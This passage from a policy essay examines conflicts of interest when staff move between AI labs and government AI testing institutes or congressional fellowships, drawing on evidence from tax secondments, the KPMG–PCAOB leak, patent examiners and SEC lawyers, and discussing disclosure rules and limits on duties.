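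The letter does less to answer the criticism that lab recruits bring the labs' opinions with them, because many people inside the labs have the same fear. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10 percent. Recruits who share that fear may favour tests for loss of human control over tests for, say, biased decisions about welfare claims. They may be right to do so, but an institute that hires mainly from a few companies will have trouble telling whether its priorities come from the evidence or from opinions common where its staff learned the subject.

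The other serious objection is that someone on a two-year "tour of duty" may need a new employer soon after judging the companies that pay best, and some institute staff do move on to labs. This applies as much to a recruit from Harvard as to one from OpenAI, so an institute can't avoid the problem by checking only where applicants used to work. It can find out whether lab ties are affecting its results by having people who have never worked for a lab, and don't plan to, repeat some of the tests without seeing the first team's conclusions.

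## Evidence from tax, finance and patents on whether such staff change decisions

Nobody seems to have run that comparison at an AI institute. The best evidence on whether outside ties change official decisions comes from tax departments, financial regulators and patent offices, which have exchanged staff with private firms for decades. Researchers have matched some of these agencies' decisions to the later careers of the officials who made them.

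### Four possible reasons for a lenient decision

Suppose a government tester concludes that a lab's new model is safe to release, while most of her colleagues would have demanded changes.

An official may favour whoever pays her. If so, she would probably be lenient only towards that company, and only while it pays her.

She may be hoping for a job, in which case we would expect her to be lenient with every company she would like to work for, including those that never hire her, and most lenient when they are recruiting.

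She may also be lenient because she thinks as the labs do, not because she wants to please anyone. After five years at one lab, she may regard a certain level of risk as normal. Her leniency should then extend to any lab that works in a similar way, and it should persist after she has sold her shares and decided to stay in government for good.

Or she may know more than her colleagues and be right. If so, the models she clears should cause no more trouble than the models they clear, so her record can help test this explanation. A quicker check is to hide the developer's name. A tester who relies on expertise should reach the same verdict, while one who wants to do a favour won't know whom to favour unless she recognises the model. Hiding the name would not expose shared assumptions, since she would apply them to every model. To detect those, the institute would have to compare her verdicts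 with those of equally skilled testers who learned the work elsewhere.

### Accountants on loan to the British Treasury

In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, questioned the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, about tax avoidance. All four lent staff to the government to give technical advice on tax law. The government was short of this expertise. HMRC, the tax authority, had 65 specialists in transfer pricing, the prices that parts of one multinational charge each other, while the four firms had about 250.

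The committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, objected that the secondees returned to their firms with the "inside knowledge and insight" to find loopholes in the new laws, in a statement published in UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013). Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support* describes an example she had raised at a hearing that January. A KPMG employee had been the Treasury's lead policy adviser on the patent box, which taxes income from patents at a lower rate, and then joined a KPMG team that advised clients on using it. International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms* reports that the employee, Jonathan Bridges, denied looking for loopholes for clients to exploit.

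The firms and HMRC replied that secondees had little power. Bill Dodwell, Deloitte's head of tax policy, said in Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’* that his firm's secondees reported to experienced officials and had "never driven any policy initiative". Jane McCormick, KPMG's head of tax, said her firm's secondees did not write legislation or make policy decisions. Taxation's *The Public Accounts Committee is wrong about the loaning of tax advisers* (2013) defended the practice, arguing that HMRC needs wide commercial knowledge. Jim Harra of HMRC said that the government took very few secondees and that senior officials directed them closely, but added, "Clearly, they do go back out with some expertise."

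This was Hodge's complaint, and the firms didn't really deny it. McCormick said that secondees learned what Parliament intended and how the rules would work, which left KPMG "well placed to help our clients" comply. Dodwell said Deloitte received no fee for lending someone to the Office of Tax Simplification, but the firm gets back an employee whose advice is worth more to clients. According to Regfollower, one accounting firm mentioned in its marketing that its staff had advised the government on the patent box.

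There is much less evidence that secondees changed the law itself. Hodge told McCormick that the "so-called technical support" was "you guys writing the legislation", but neither her statement nor the reports of the hearing identify a clause that Bridges slanted towards KPMG's clients. McCormick said the patent box was supposed to attract business to Britain and was doing so. A generous clause could therefore reflect government policy rather than Bridges's influence. To find out, someone would have to compare drafts from before and after his advice and check whether his changes helped KPMG's clients more than other companies with patents.

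Shared assumptions would be even harder to detect. The Treasury also consulted working groups of business representatives on how to tax foreign subsidiaries. A BBC journalist asked the minister responsible, David Gauke, who in those groups argued against driving tax rates down. Gauke answered that he met plenty of people with other views, and that the groups were there to provide the affected businesses' expertise. If everyone in a group works for or advises large companies, they may all see a rule that suits large companies as a technical improvement.

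The UK Government rejected the committee's idea of a code of conduct to deal with these conflicts and relied instead on a three-way agreement between the Treasury, the secondee and the secondee's employer. Under the agreement, the secondee must keep official information confidential and report any potential conflict immediately. Such an agreement forbids secondees from telling their firms about an unpublished clause, but it does little about the advice they sell once the clause is law, because by then the text is public and they are selling their understanding of it.

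The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has long brought in accountants from private practice. Its Professional Accounting Fellows spend two years in the chief accountant's office, where they help develop rules and answer companies' accounting questions. The SEC pays them, so unlike the British secondees, they don't serve a firm and the government at the same time. But a fellow who expects to return to a large accounting firm still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

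### How KPMG got the audit regulator's inspection plans

Moves between a regulator and a firm did more obvious damage at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the audits of American public companies. In its 2013 inspections, the board found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent the year before. KPMG made better results a priority, and the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how some of the firm's senior staff pursued them.

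KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected its audits. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year and the criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, colleagues took him to lunch and asked about the inspections. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Within about a week, Sweet sent his boss the list.

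The 2015 list came too late to help KPMG much, because the firm had already locked its records for all but two of the audits. Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder also allegedly gave him access to confidential material while she was still a PCAOB inspector, and she joined KPMG that August. Another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, then allegedly leaked inspection plans to Holder while he was seeking a job at KPMG, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*.

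KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review and revise the records of audits they had already signed off, and the firm's inspection results improved substantially. In 2017 KPMG obtained the list again, but others at the firm found out and reported it before anyone changed the records. KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls.

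The leaks could help KPMG even if its inspectors were honest, because an inspector who opened one of the revised files would have found fewer faults to report. Recusal would not have prevented this, because the people who leaked didn't need to take part in any decision about KPMG. The case can't show how often such leaks happen, but it shows two motives for them. Wada allegedly leaked while he wanted a job, and Sweet's new employer pressured him to prove his loyalty.

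An AI evaluator who moved to a lab could do similar harm by telling it which tests the institute would run. The lab could then train its model to pass them without making it safer in other respects. Sweet also sent a KPMG partner the PCAOB's confidential comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win business from a different Spanish bank. The AI equivalent would be telling a lab what the institute had found in a rival's model.

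### Patent examiners and the law firms that hired them

The most convincing evidence that officials favour firms they hope to work for comes from the US patent office. Examiners there decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched just over a million applications decided between 2001 and 2016 to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

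The patent office was an unusually good place to test this. Within each specialised unit, it assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners can't help a favoured firm by choosing its strongest applications. Each examiner also handles applications from many firms, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same person treated a future employer and other firms.

Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 patents per 100 applications.

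Examiners may grant more patents to their future employers because they hope for a job, or because they admire a firm's work and later apply there. To separate these explanations, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that did not hire the examiner but had offices in the same ZIP code as the one that did. Examiners granted those firms 6.2 to 11 percent more patents too. The advantage for future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Examiners who later left for law firms were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The hope of a job explains these results much better than shared assumptions, which would not rise and fall with the job market.

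Expertise doesn't explain them either. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common though rough measure of quality. But the other patents these examiners granted received about 6 to 9 percent more citations than those granted by their colleagues. These examiners seem to have been good at their jobs but lowered their standards for particular firms.

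Tabakovic and Wollmann can't tell whether anyone made a deal, and they think an unspoken understanding is more likely. They also don't conclude that the government should restrict examiners' later jobs, since the prospect of such jobs may attract able people and make them work harder. Patent examiners also have unusual freedom. Even junior examiners decide largely alone, and their supervisors are often too busy to do more than approve their decisions.

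The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2016 study by Cornaggia and colleagues, which found that credit rating analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

### SEC lawyers who left for private practice

Research on the SEC's lawyers suggests almost the opposite. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases that the SEC filed between 1990 and 2007 over false company accounts. By 2011, about 31 percent of them had joined private law firms. For each case, the researchers recorded how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

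SEC lawyers who left for law firms won more than their colleagues in cases with monetary damages, and did no differently on the other two measures, criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. Their results should have been softer if they had gone easy on companies to please future employers. The toughest were those who went to firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. For each additional case that the future employer had defended in the sample, damages were 28 percent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 percent more likely and charges against the chief executive were 7.4 percent more likely. deHaan and colleagues conclude that the lawyers were mostly building up and showing off their skill.

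Talented lawyers may also both win bigger cases and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to control for this with data on education and experience. They also note that if ability were the whole explanation, every successful leaver should have looked tough, including those who joined firms with little SEC work. Either way, the public got tough enforcement from lawyers who were about to leave for private jobs. But if talent is the whole explanation, the hope of getting those jobs did not make enforcement tougher.

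However, on some measures, lawyers who later joined specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, where they were close to senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. That would make sense if some firms hire for contacts and others for skill.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, and found no systematic difference in their results. This is the nearest these studies get to lab recruits, and it is mildly reassuring. But the sample had only 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, few enough to miss a modest bias, and the lawyers had worked for firms that defend companies, not for the companies themselves.

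The study's biggest gap is that it begins after the SEC has filed charges. An SEC lawyer could do a company a much larger favour by never bringing a case. Michael Smallberg of POGO made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". deHaan and colleagues had no data on investigations that the SEC dropped, and they left out rule-making and the agency's senior leaders.

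Research on bank regulators is broadly consistent with the SEC study. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tracked regulators' careers through published CVs and found that more of them left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators trade leniency for jobs. However, Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that studies of this kind compare whole states or periods. Such comparisons would probably miss one examiner's leniency toward one bank.

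### Why the results point in different directions

The two main studies could both be right because they measured different things. deHaan and colleagues asked whether lawyers who left were tougher on average than those who stayed, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether an examiner treated a future employer better than other firms. Suppose a lawyer handles ten cases of equal size. In nine she wins 20 percent more than her colleagues would, and in the tenth, against a client of her future employer, she wins 50 percent less. Her average is still 13 percent above theirs, so a comparison of averages would not reveal her leniency in the tenth case.

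Employers also want different things from SEC lawyers and patent examiners. A firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who know how to win such cases, and an effective prosecutor has shown that she does. A patent law firm benefits immediately from every grant and learns little about an examiner's talent from a rejection. Visibility probably matters too. SEC lawyers usually work in small teams and argue in court, where a weak case would embarrass them, but few people will reread an examiner's decision to grant a patent.

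Neither study is much use for detecting shared assumptions, because both compare officials with colleagues in the same agency, who may hold the same views. An article in ProMarket suggests that SEC lawyers may pick up a dislike of investors' class actions from the defence lawyers they deal with, since they seldom meet the lawyers who bring them. This is plausible, but only a hypothesis. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. They are more concerned about the heads of SEC divisions, whose moves in and out of the agency may expose it to cultural biases, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025).

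### How far this applies to AI

Staff at AISI and CAISI resemble both the SEC lawyers and the patent examiners. Breaking through a model's safeguards demonstrates skill that labs hire for, so a tester who wants a lab job has a reason to find flaws, as an SEC lawyer has a reason to win. But staff must also judge how serious a flaw is and whether the lab's fix is good enough. Those judgements matter a great deal to the lab, do little to demonstrate skill and often stay private, so they are more like an examiner's decision to grant a patent. If the comparison holds, testers who hope to join a lab would find as many flaws as their colleagues but rate them as less serious.

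The temptation may also be greater in AI. At least 22 law firms each hired eight or more patent examiners, so an examiner who offended one firm still had many others to choose from. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a tester who wants to work on the most advanced models will often be judging a possible employer. A former examiner with a law degree could start at up to $160,000, about one and a half to two times the usual pay of an examiner with two years' service. The gap between government and AI lab pay can be much wider.

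The Treasury's secondees are the closest comparison for fellows in Congress, since they also helped write laws. But Bridges went back to a firm that sold advice on the law he had worked on, and Horizon and AAAS fellows have no such firm to return to. A Tech Force manager on leave is more like Bridges. None of the studies covers a foundation that pays for staff because it cares about policy. Such a foundation would probably influence decisions through shared assumptions, where the evidence is weakest.

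Research on AI policy itself has so far relied on what insiders believe. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about the industry's influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy, and seven described officials deferring to the industry because of its status. The interviews are a useful record of what informed people suspected in the early years of AI legislation, but they can't show that any decision would have been different without the industry's influence.

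No published study appears to have measured whether funded fellows change bills, or whether lab recruits change evaluations. To study fellows, a researcher would need a list of placements with dates and funders, and a list of the offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one. Those offices exist, since Wagstaff's programme had far more openings than fellows. The researcher could then compare the AI bills that both groups of offices introduced before and after the fellows arrived, and check how closely those bills matched the funders' published positions. Fellows probably prefer offices that are already active on AI, which would exaggerate their apparent effect, so a stronger study would use a programme that chose by lottery which offices to introduce them to.

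Even then, there may be too few offices to detect an effect. Suppose half of all offices would introduce an AI bill without a fellow, and having a fellow raises the chance by 10 percentage points, about the size of the effect on patents. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need nearly 400 offices with a fellow and as many without, but Congress has only 535 voting members. They would have to cover many years or settle for detecting only very large effects.

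An AI institute could learn more from its own staff, because each tester can grade hundreds of a model's answers. It could give former lab employees and other testers the same dangerous answers to grade, and randomly change the developer's name on some of them. If the former lab employees grade an answer as less serious only when they think their old lab's model wrote it, they are favouring the lab. If they are more lenient than other testers whatever the name, they may have absorbed the labs' assumptions, or they may understand the danger better. The institute would have to check how much harm such answers do in practice to know which.

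## What is disclosed and what disclosure should show

A researcher who wanted to list fellows with their dates and funders could build part of the list from Senate records, but House records would add very little. For federal agencies and AISI, she would mostly find disclosures of senior staff's interests.

### What Congress publishes

A senator must report anyone paid from outside the US government who works in the senator's office for at least eight hours a week, for more than four weeks in a year. The form, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), has boxes for the fellow's office, weekly hours, dates and pay, and for the paying organisation's name and address. The senator files it soon after the fellow's fourth week, again every quarter, and within a week of the fellow's departure. The Senate makes these forms public,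 but they have no box for the fellow's duties, investments or past employers, or for the paying organisation's donors.

Many disclosure forms are never filed. POGO compared the Senate's files with an AAAS alumni directory, which listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. Only 30 percent of those fellows had filed both the pay report and the agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct. About 14 percent of the pay reports filed between 2016 and 2018 did not name the payer. Stretton writes in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* that one senator's office filed 82 reports from 1997 to 2000 and none from 2001 to 2011, although alumni lists show that it had fellows in 2009. Compliance may have improved since. When Stretton testified, during the pandemic, people could read the forms only by visiting a Senate office in Washington.

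Well-paid Senate fellows must disclose much more. Under the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Financial Disclosure Instructions for Calendar Year 2023* (2024), fellows must file a public financial report if their sponsor pays them at least 120 percent of the lowest basic salary at GS-15, the top ordinary federal grade. That comes to $151,661 in 2026, according to the House Committee on Ethics' *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026), which applies the same formula to House staff. Most Horizon fellows earn just under that, but the senior ones earn well over it and would have to file if they worked in the Senate.

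The report covers assets, debts, outside positions and agreements about future jobs. It is due within 30 days of starting, every May 15, and within 30 days of leaving. Senior Senate employees must also report share trades within weeks, but fellows don't have to, so a fellow who bought Nvidia shares in September could wait until the following May to disclose the purchase.

The House appears to have no equivalent. Stretton testified that the House kept no records on fellows and didn't require disclosure of who paid them. The House committee's 2026 memo applies its pay thresholds to officers and employees and doesn't mention fellows. A senior Horizon fellow might therefore publish a full list of investments when working for a senator but nothing when working for a representative.

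Some programmes voluntarily publish information that the Senate doesn't collect. Open Philanthropy published biographies of the 15 people in the first class of what became the Horizon fellowship. Two worked in Congress, three in federal agencies and ten at think tanks. The biographies showed that the fellow supporting Senator Martin Heinrich's technology work had previously worked for Nvidia. They didn't include the fellows' pay, investments or any subjects they had to avoid.

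Nonprofit tax returns help trace grants between nonprofits, but are less useful for identifying the original source of the money. A charity such as AAAS must list the larger grants it makes, but it can remove its donors' names from the public copy. Companies don't file such returns, so a direct gift from Microsoft to AAAS needn't appear in either organisation's public tax filings. There is also a delay, since a charity that makes a grant in January 2026 can wait until November 2027 to file, by which time a one-year fellowship may have ended.

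### What federal agencies publish

Senior federal officials file a public financial report, Form 278e. By law, they must report income, gifts, debts, property and business positions, among other things, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure in the U.S. Government*. The public knows about Scott Kupor's Robinhood shares because he had to report selling them.

Less senior staff may have to file a confidential report, Form 450, if they have discretion over contracts or grants, or regulate or audit outside organisations. The report doesn't include the value of their assets, according to *Confidential Financial Disclosure*, an archived guide from the Office of Government Ethics. Ethics officials can read it, but the regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, gives agencies no discretion to release it to the public.

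A Tech Force manager at GS-14 would normally be too junior to have to file a public financial disclosure form. A company could therefore lose a contract without being able to check whether the manager who advised on it owned shares in the winning company.

The Office of Government Ethics applies the same seniority test to people on IPA assignments. Its *Application of the Financial Disclosure Requirements to Detailees* (2002) requires a public report from assignees whose posts are equivalent to those of public filers. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) leaves the first decision on whether an assignee must file the confidential form to the assignee's supervisor, who knows what the work will be. But the supervisor may not know who funds the assignee's employer, and neither form covers that employer's donors.

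Agencies don't routinely publish IPA agreements, so Senator Grassley had to ask for copies. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may black out personal details.

A researcher who joins CAISI from an AI lab on a special pay rate above the ordinary federal ceiling would probably have to file a public financial disclosure report. A junior tester from a lab wouldn't, so outsiders can't find out whether the person who tested Anthropic's safeguards still has Anthropic shares.

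### What Britain publishes

The British government has published a fairly detailed register entry for AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, and much less about the people who run its tests. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) lists five companies, including Anthropic and Stability AI, whose shares he sold or arranged not to profit from. It also lists his directorships and his role at the investment firm Plural.

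The entry gives no values and doesn't name the other investments, Hogarth's or his wife's, that the department judged to be outside AISI's scope. That judgement may be right, but without the names readers can't check it or tell if AISI later began work that affected one of those companies.

The department published the entry under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies, which doesn't cover AISI researchers. Civil servants must declare relevant interests to their department, but departments don't normally publish those of junior staff. The public therefore can't tell how many of AISI's more than 100 technical staff still own shares in a lab.

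### Who paid for the AAAS fellows

A reader who saw only AAAS's name on a Senate form would not learn that five technology companies gave about 35 percent of the money for its 2023 AI cohort and that Horizon gave $150,000. These figures don't establish the total cost, so the following table assumes a budget of $1.2 million, or $200,000 for each of the six fellows.

| Source | Share of assumed budget | Total | Per fellow |
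|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia | 35% | $420,000 | $70,000 |
| Horizon | 12.5% | $150,000 | $25,000 |
| Other foundations, nonprofits and individuals | 52.5% | $630,000 | $105,000 |

The companies' share is 35 percent regardless of the budget's size. Horizon's share would be 15 percent of a $1 million budget and 7.5 percent of a $2 million budget.

Horizon's money came partly from Open Philanthropy. Horizon paid AAAS out of general funds, so nobody can match the gift to a particular donor, but it is reasonable to divide it in the same proportions as Horizon's income. Open Philanthropy's share of that income is unknown. If it were 60 percent, $90,000 of the gift would count as Open Philanthropy's, or 7.5 percent of the assumed AAAS budget.

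The combined figure for the companies also doesn't show how much each one gave. If they gave equal amounts, each paid $84,000, or 7 percent of the assumed budget. If Microsoft gave $300,000 and the others $30,000 each, Microsoft paid for a quarter of the programme. A senator would want to know if Microsoft gave that much before asking a fellow to work on a bill about cloud computing. Among the other donors, Craig Mundie, who proposed the cohort, told Bordelon that he had put in a "small amount" of his own money.

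The Senate doesn't clearly require an office to identify who funds the organization that pays a fellow. Its rule, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, covers "the identity of the source of the compensation" and the amount. POGO found four fellows whose forms correctly named the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies as the payer. The institute's sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute, but the forms didn't have to list them. Stretton found a form that named AAAS as the payer when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' association with its own policy agenda.

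### What an adequate disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure should let an outsider see who could gain from a fellow's work. The host office could publish it online within 30 days of the start date and update it whenever the fellow's duties, funding or holdings changed. It should also record any serious talks the fellow has with prospective employers. House employees paid more than $130,500 must already notify their ethics committee within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private-sector job.

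The fellowship programme would name every original donor that covered at least 5 percent of its costs, and every AI company that gave any amount. To identify the original donors, it would trace grants back through other nonprofits, as in the Horizon calculation. Without the separate rule for AI companies, a company that gave $30,000 to a $1.2 million programme would not be named, because it covered only 2.5 percent of the costs.

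The people and organisations in these two examples are invented. A real form would name the organisations.

| | Fellow | Secondee |
|---|---|---|
| Host office | A senator on the Commerce Committee | A government institute that tests AI models |
| Duties | Analyses AI bills, including one on licensing; drafts hearing questions | Builds software for running tests; doesn't grade the results |
| Start and end | September 1, 2026 to August 31, 2027 | January 11, 2027 to January 10, 2028 |
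| Payer | A science nonprofit, $130,000 a year | A cloud company; the institute refunds 60 percent |
| Original donors | A foundation that supports AI licensing, 30 percent, through a second nonprofit; a chipmaker, 4 percent | None; the company uses its own money |
| Employers in the past five years | A university; before that, a frontier lab until 2023 | The cloud company |
| Kinds of holdings | Index funds; no individual shares | Vested and unvested shares in the cloud company |
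| Right of return | None | A guaranteed job at the same grade |
| Recusals | Bills on chip exports and chip subsidies | Purchases of computing power; tests of models from a lab that rents the company's data centres |

The fellow has no shares in a company that licensing would affect and no job waiting for her. But the foundation that paid almost a third of her programme's costs supports the law she is analysing. Her senator might still decide that she is the best person for the work and ask someone with different funding to check her memo.

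The secondee has no donors, but he owns shares in his company and has a guaranteed job there. The company sells to an AI lab, so if a bad test result delayed the lab's product, his company could lose business. Few readers would guess this from the company's name, so the form has to include the reason he recuses himself.

The entry for duties should name the bills a fellow worked on, once they are public, so that people don't have to learn of this work from a senator's thanks, as they did with Benjamin Reinke. POGO found a second fellow who worked on the same energy bill as Reinke. Her sponsor, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, paid her $90,868 that year and probably would have benefited from the bill.

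This paperwork seems manageable. When POGO ran its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019, it published each fellow's stipend, length of service and supervising office. It also asked finalists about their affiliations, and sometimes fellows had to sell assets or recuse themselves from work as a result. Stretton said none of this was an undue burden. Tracing donors would add work, but a programme would have to do it only once per cohort.

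### How much should be public?

David Skaggs's call for full disclosure is convincing as applied to large funders. They choose to pay for staff in a public office, and those who want to stay anonymous can give to something else. If disclosure were required, some would probably stop giving, and some offices would lose a fellow they can't afford to replace. But Google and Facebook put their names on Congressional Black Caucus Foundation fellowships, so publicity doesn't deter every donor.

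The case for public disclosure is weaker for the personal finances of technical staff. An institute that tests whether AI can help people make biological weapons has to assume that foreign intelligence services want to know who works there. A public list of testers with their debts and unvested shares would help those services decide whom to approach. Testers could also face harassment from people angry about a test result, especially if their names appeared beside it.

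AISI could avoid most of this danger by publishing totals: how many testers used to work for each lab, how many still own shares in one, and how often staff stood aside from a test. If only one tester came from a small lab, AISI could group that lab with others. An independent ethics officer would need to see the names and check the figures, and MPs could question the officer in private if something looked wrong.

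Congressional fellows have less reason to expect anonymity, since programmes already publish their names and biographies. Even so, naming the companies in which a fellow owns shares, without the amounts, would usually be enough for readers to judge a conflict, provided the host office knows the amounts. Readers don't need the fellow's home address or bank balance.

### Does disclosure improve advice?

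Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser's advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers could inspect the jars up close before suggesting a figure. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

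Estimators who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who weren't told. Cain and his colleagues suggested that some advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the other person knew about the conflict, and that some may have raised their figures because they expected a discount. The same three researchers found a similar pattern with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

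Disclosure can also put pressure on the person being advised. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advisers less after hearing about a conflict of interest but were more likely to follow their advice. Turning it down could seem like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

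Disclosure had better results in other experiments. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

These findings are a good reason to have fellows list their conflicts on a form that the chief of staff reads before assigning work, rather than rely on them to mention conflicts in a meeting. The chief of staff can then choose a second reviewer without having to challenge a fellow in person. The findings also suggest that some lab recruits would sell their shares before joining an institute if they knew they would have to report them.

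The harmful effects may be smaller in a Senate office than in the experiments. Advisers in the experiments were usually strangers giving advice once, while a fellow works with the same people for a year and can lose their trust. But the quality of advice on an AI bill is much harder to check than the value of a jar of coins. No published experiment appears to have tested disclosure with legislative staff.

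Disclosure also leaves the conflict in place unless somebody acts on it. Members of Congress already publish their investments, and The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* found that at least 106 of them had household investments in AI companies or their suppliers. At least 44 of those with AI shares served on committees responsible for subjects such as AI safety and semiconductors. No law stops them from keeping the shares, and a senator who owns Nvidia shares may be the one who decides whether Nvidia's money creates a conflict for a fellow. Members also report values only in broad ranges, so The Nation could only estimate that the investments were worth between $82.8 million and $325 million.

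A disclosure form can't reveal assumptions a tester absorbed at an old job, or her hope of working for a lab she hasn't yet contacted. It also can't stop a leak. Brian Sweet could have answered every question on a form truthfully before he copied the audit regulator's inspection plans and took them to KPMG.

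## Limits on duties, shareholdings, information and later jobs

A host office that learns of a conflict can turn down the money, change the person's duties, ask them to sell their shares, deny them access to some files or restrict the jobs they take next. Each option has a drawback, usually the loss of some of the expertise the office wanted.

### Refusing the money, pooling it or replacing it

A fellowship programme can refuse money from companies with a stake in the fellows' work, as TechCongress does. If it can find other donors, it loses no expertise, because a fellow's competence doesn't depend on who pays. But those donors may be foundations with strong views on AI, and they will supply a larger share of the budget if the companies are excluded.

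In a pooled fund, donors pay into one pot and no gift goes to a particular fellow. Suppose ten donors each give a tenth of the budget, and five of them are AI companies. If one company leaves because it dislikes a fellow's memo, the programme loses only 10 percent of its money. But if Congress proposes a licensing law that all five companies oppose, they all have the same reason to leave, and the programme could lose half its budget. A programme could limit this risk by capping the industry's combined share at, say, 20 percent.

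Public money would remove the outside funder. Horizon pays a standard fellow $147,000 a year, including a payment in place of benefits, so Congress could pay 100 fellows on the same terms for $14.7 million, plus training and administration. A permanent office would cost more. Transformer puts the last annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment at $45 million in today's dollars, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. For comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google spent a combined $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI.

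Kevin Kosar calls the cost of the legislative branch a rounding error in federal spending. He says voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more. Public funding also makes expert bodies dependent on politicians. Congress closed the OTA when a new majority wanted a smaller government, and CAISI stopped publishing its research under pressure from the White House. Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, which had a study of generative AI ready six months after ChatGPT launched.

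### Keeping people off certain work

If an office takes outside money for a fellow, it can keep the fellow away from any work that affects the funder's interests, as both chambers of Congress try to do. This is easy when those interests are narrow. A fellow paid by a maker of medical scanners, for example, could work on almost every AI bill except those about medical devices. But Microsoft has an interest in nearly all AI bills, so the same rule would limit a fellow it funds to subjects she may know nothing about.

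The rule is harder to write when a foundation funds the fellow. An office could keep the fellow off any bill that the foundation or its grantees have publicly supported or opposed. That test would be easy to understand, but a foundation could avoid it by saying nothing about the bills it cares about most.

The US Defense Department limits the kind of work that borrowed company employees can do, rather than the subject. Under section 1599g of title 10 of the US Code, it can borrow an employee while the company keeps paying them. The department's *PPTE Information Paper* (2025), a summary of this Public-Private Talent Exchange, gives a term of three months to two years, renewable up to four years in total. Borrowed employees may not do work "considered inherently governmental", which broadly means decisions that only officials should make, such as awarding a contract. The company also may not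 charge their pay to the government through a federal contract.

Scott Kupor promised to limit what Tech Force members from industry can do. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that his agency would not put someone from industry in a position to make a procurement decision. He also said the government should take "some modicum of risk" for the sake of the benefits. A Tech Force manager or a borrowed engineer who can't sign a contract may still influence who gets it. At a testing institute, the equivalent of the procurement rule would let a borrowed engineer build and run tests but leave someone else to decide how serious the results are.

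### Matt Clifford's five days

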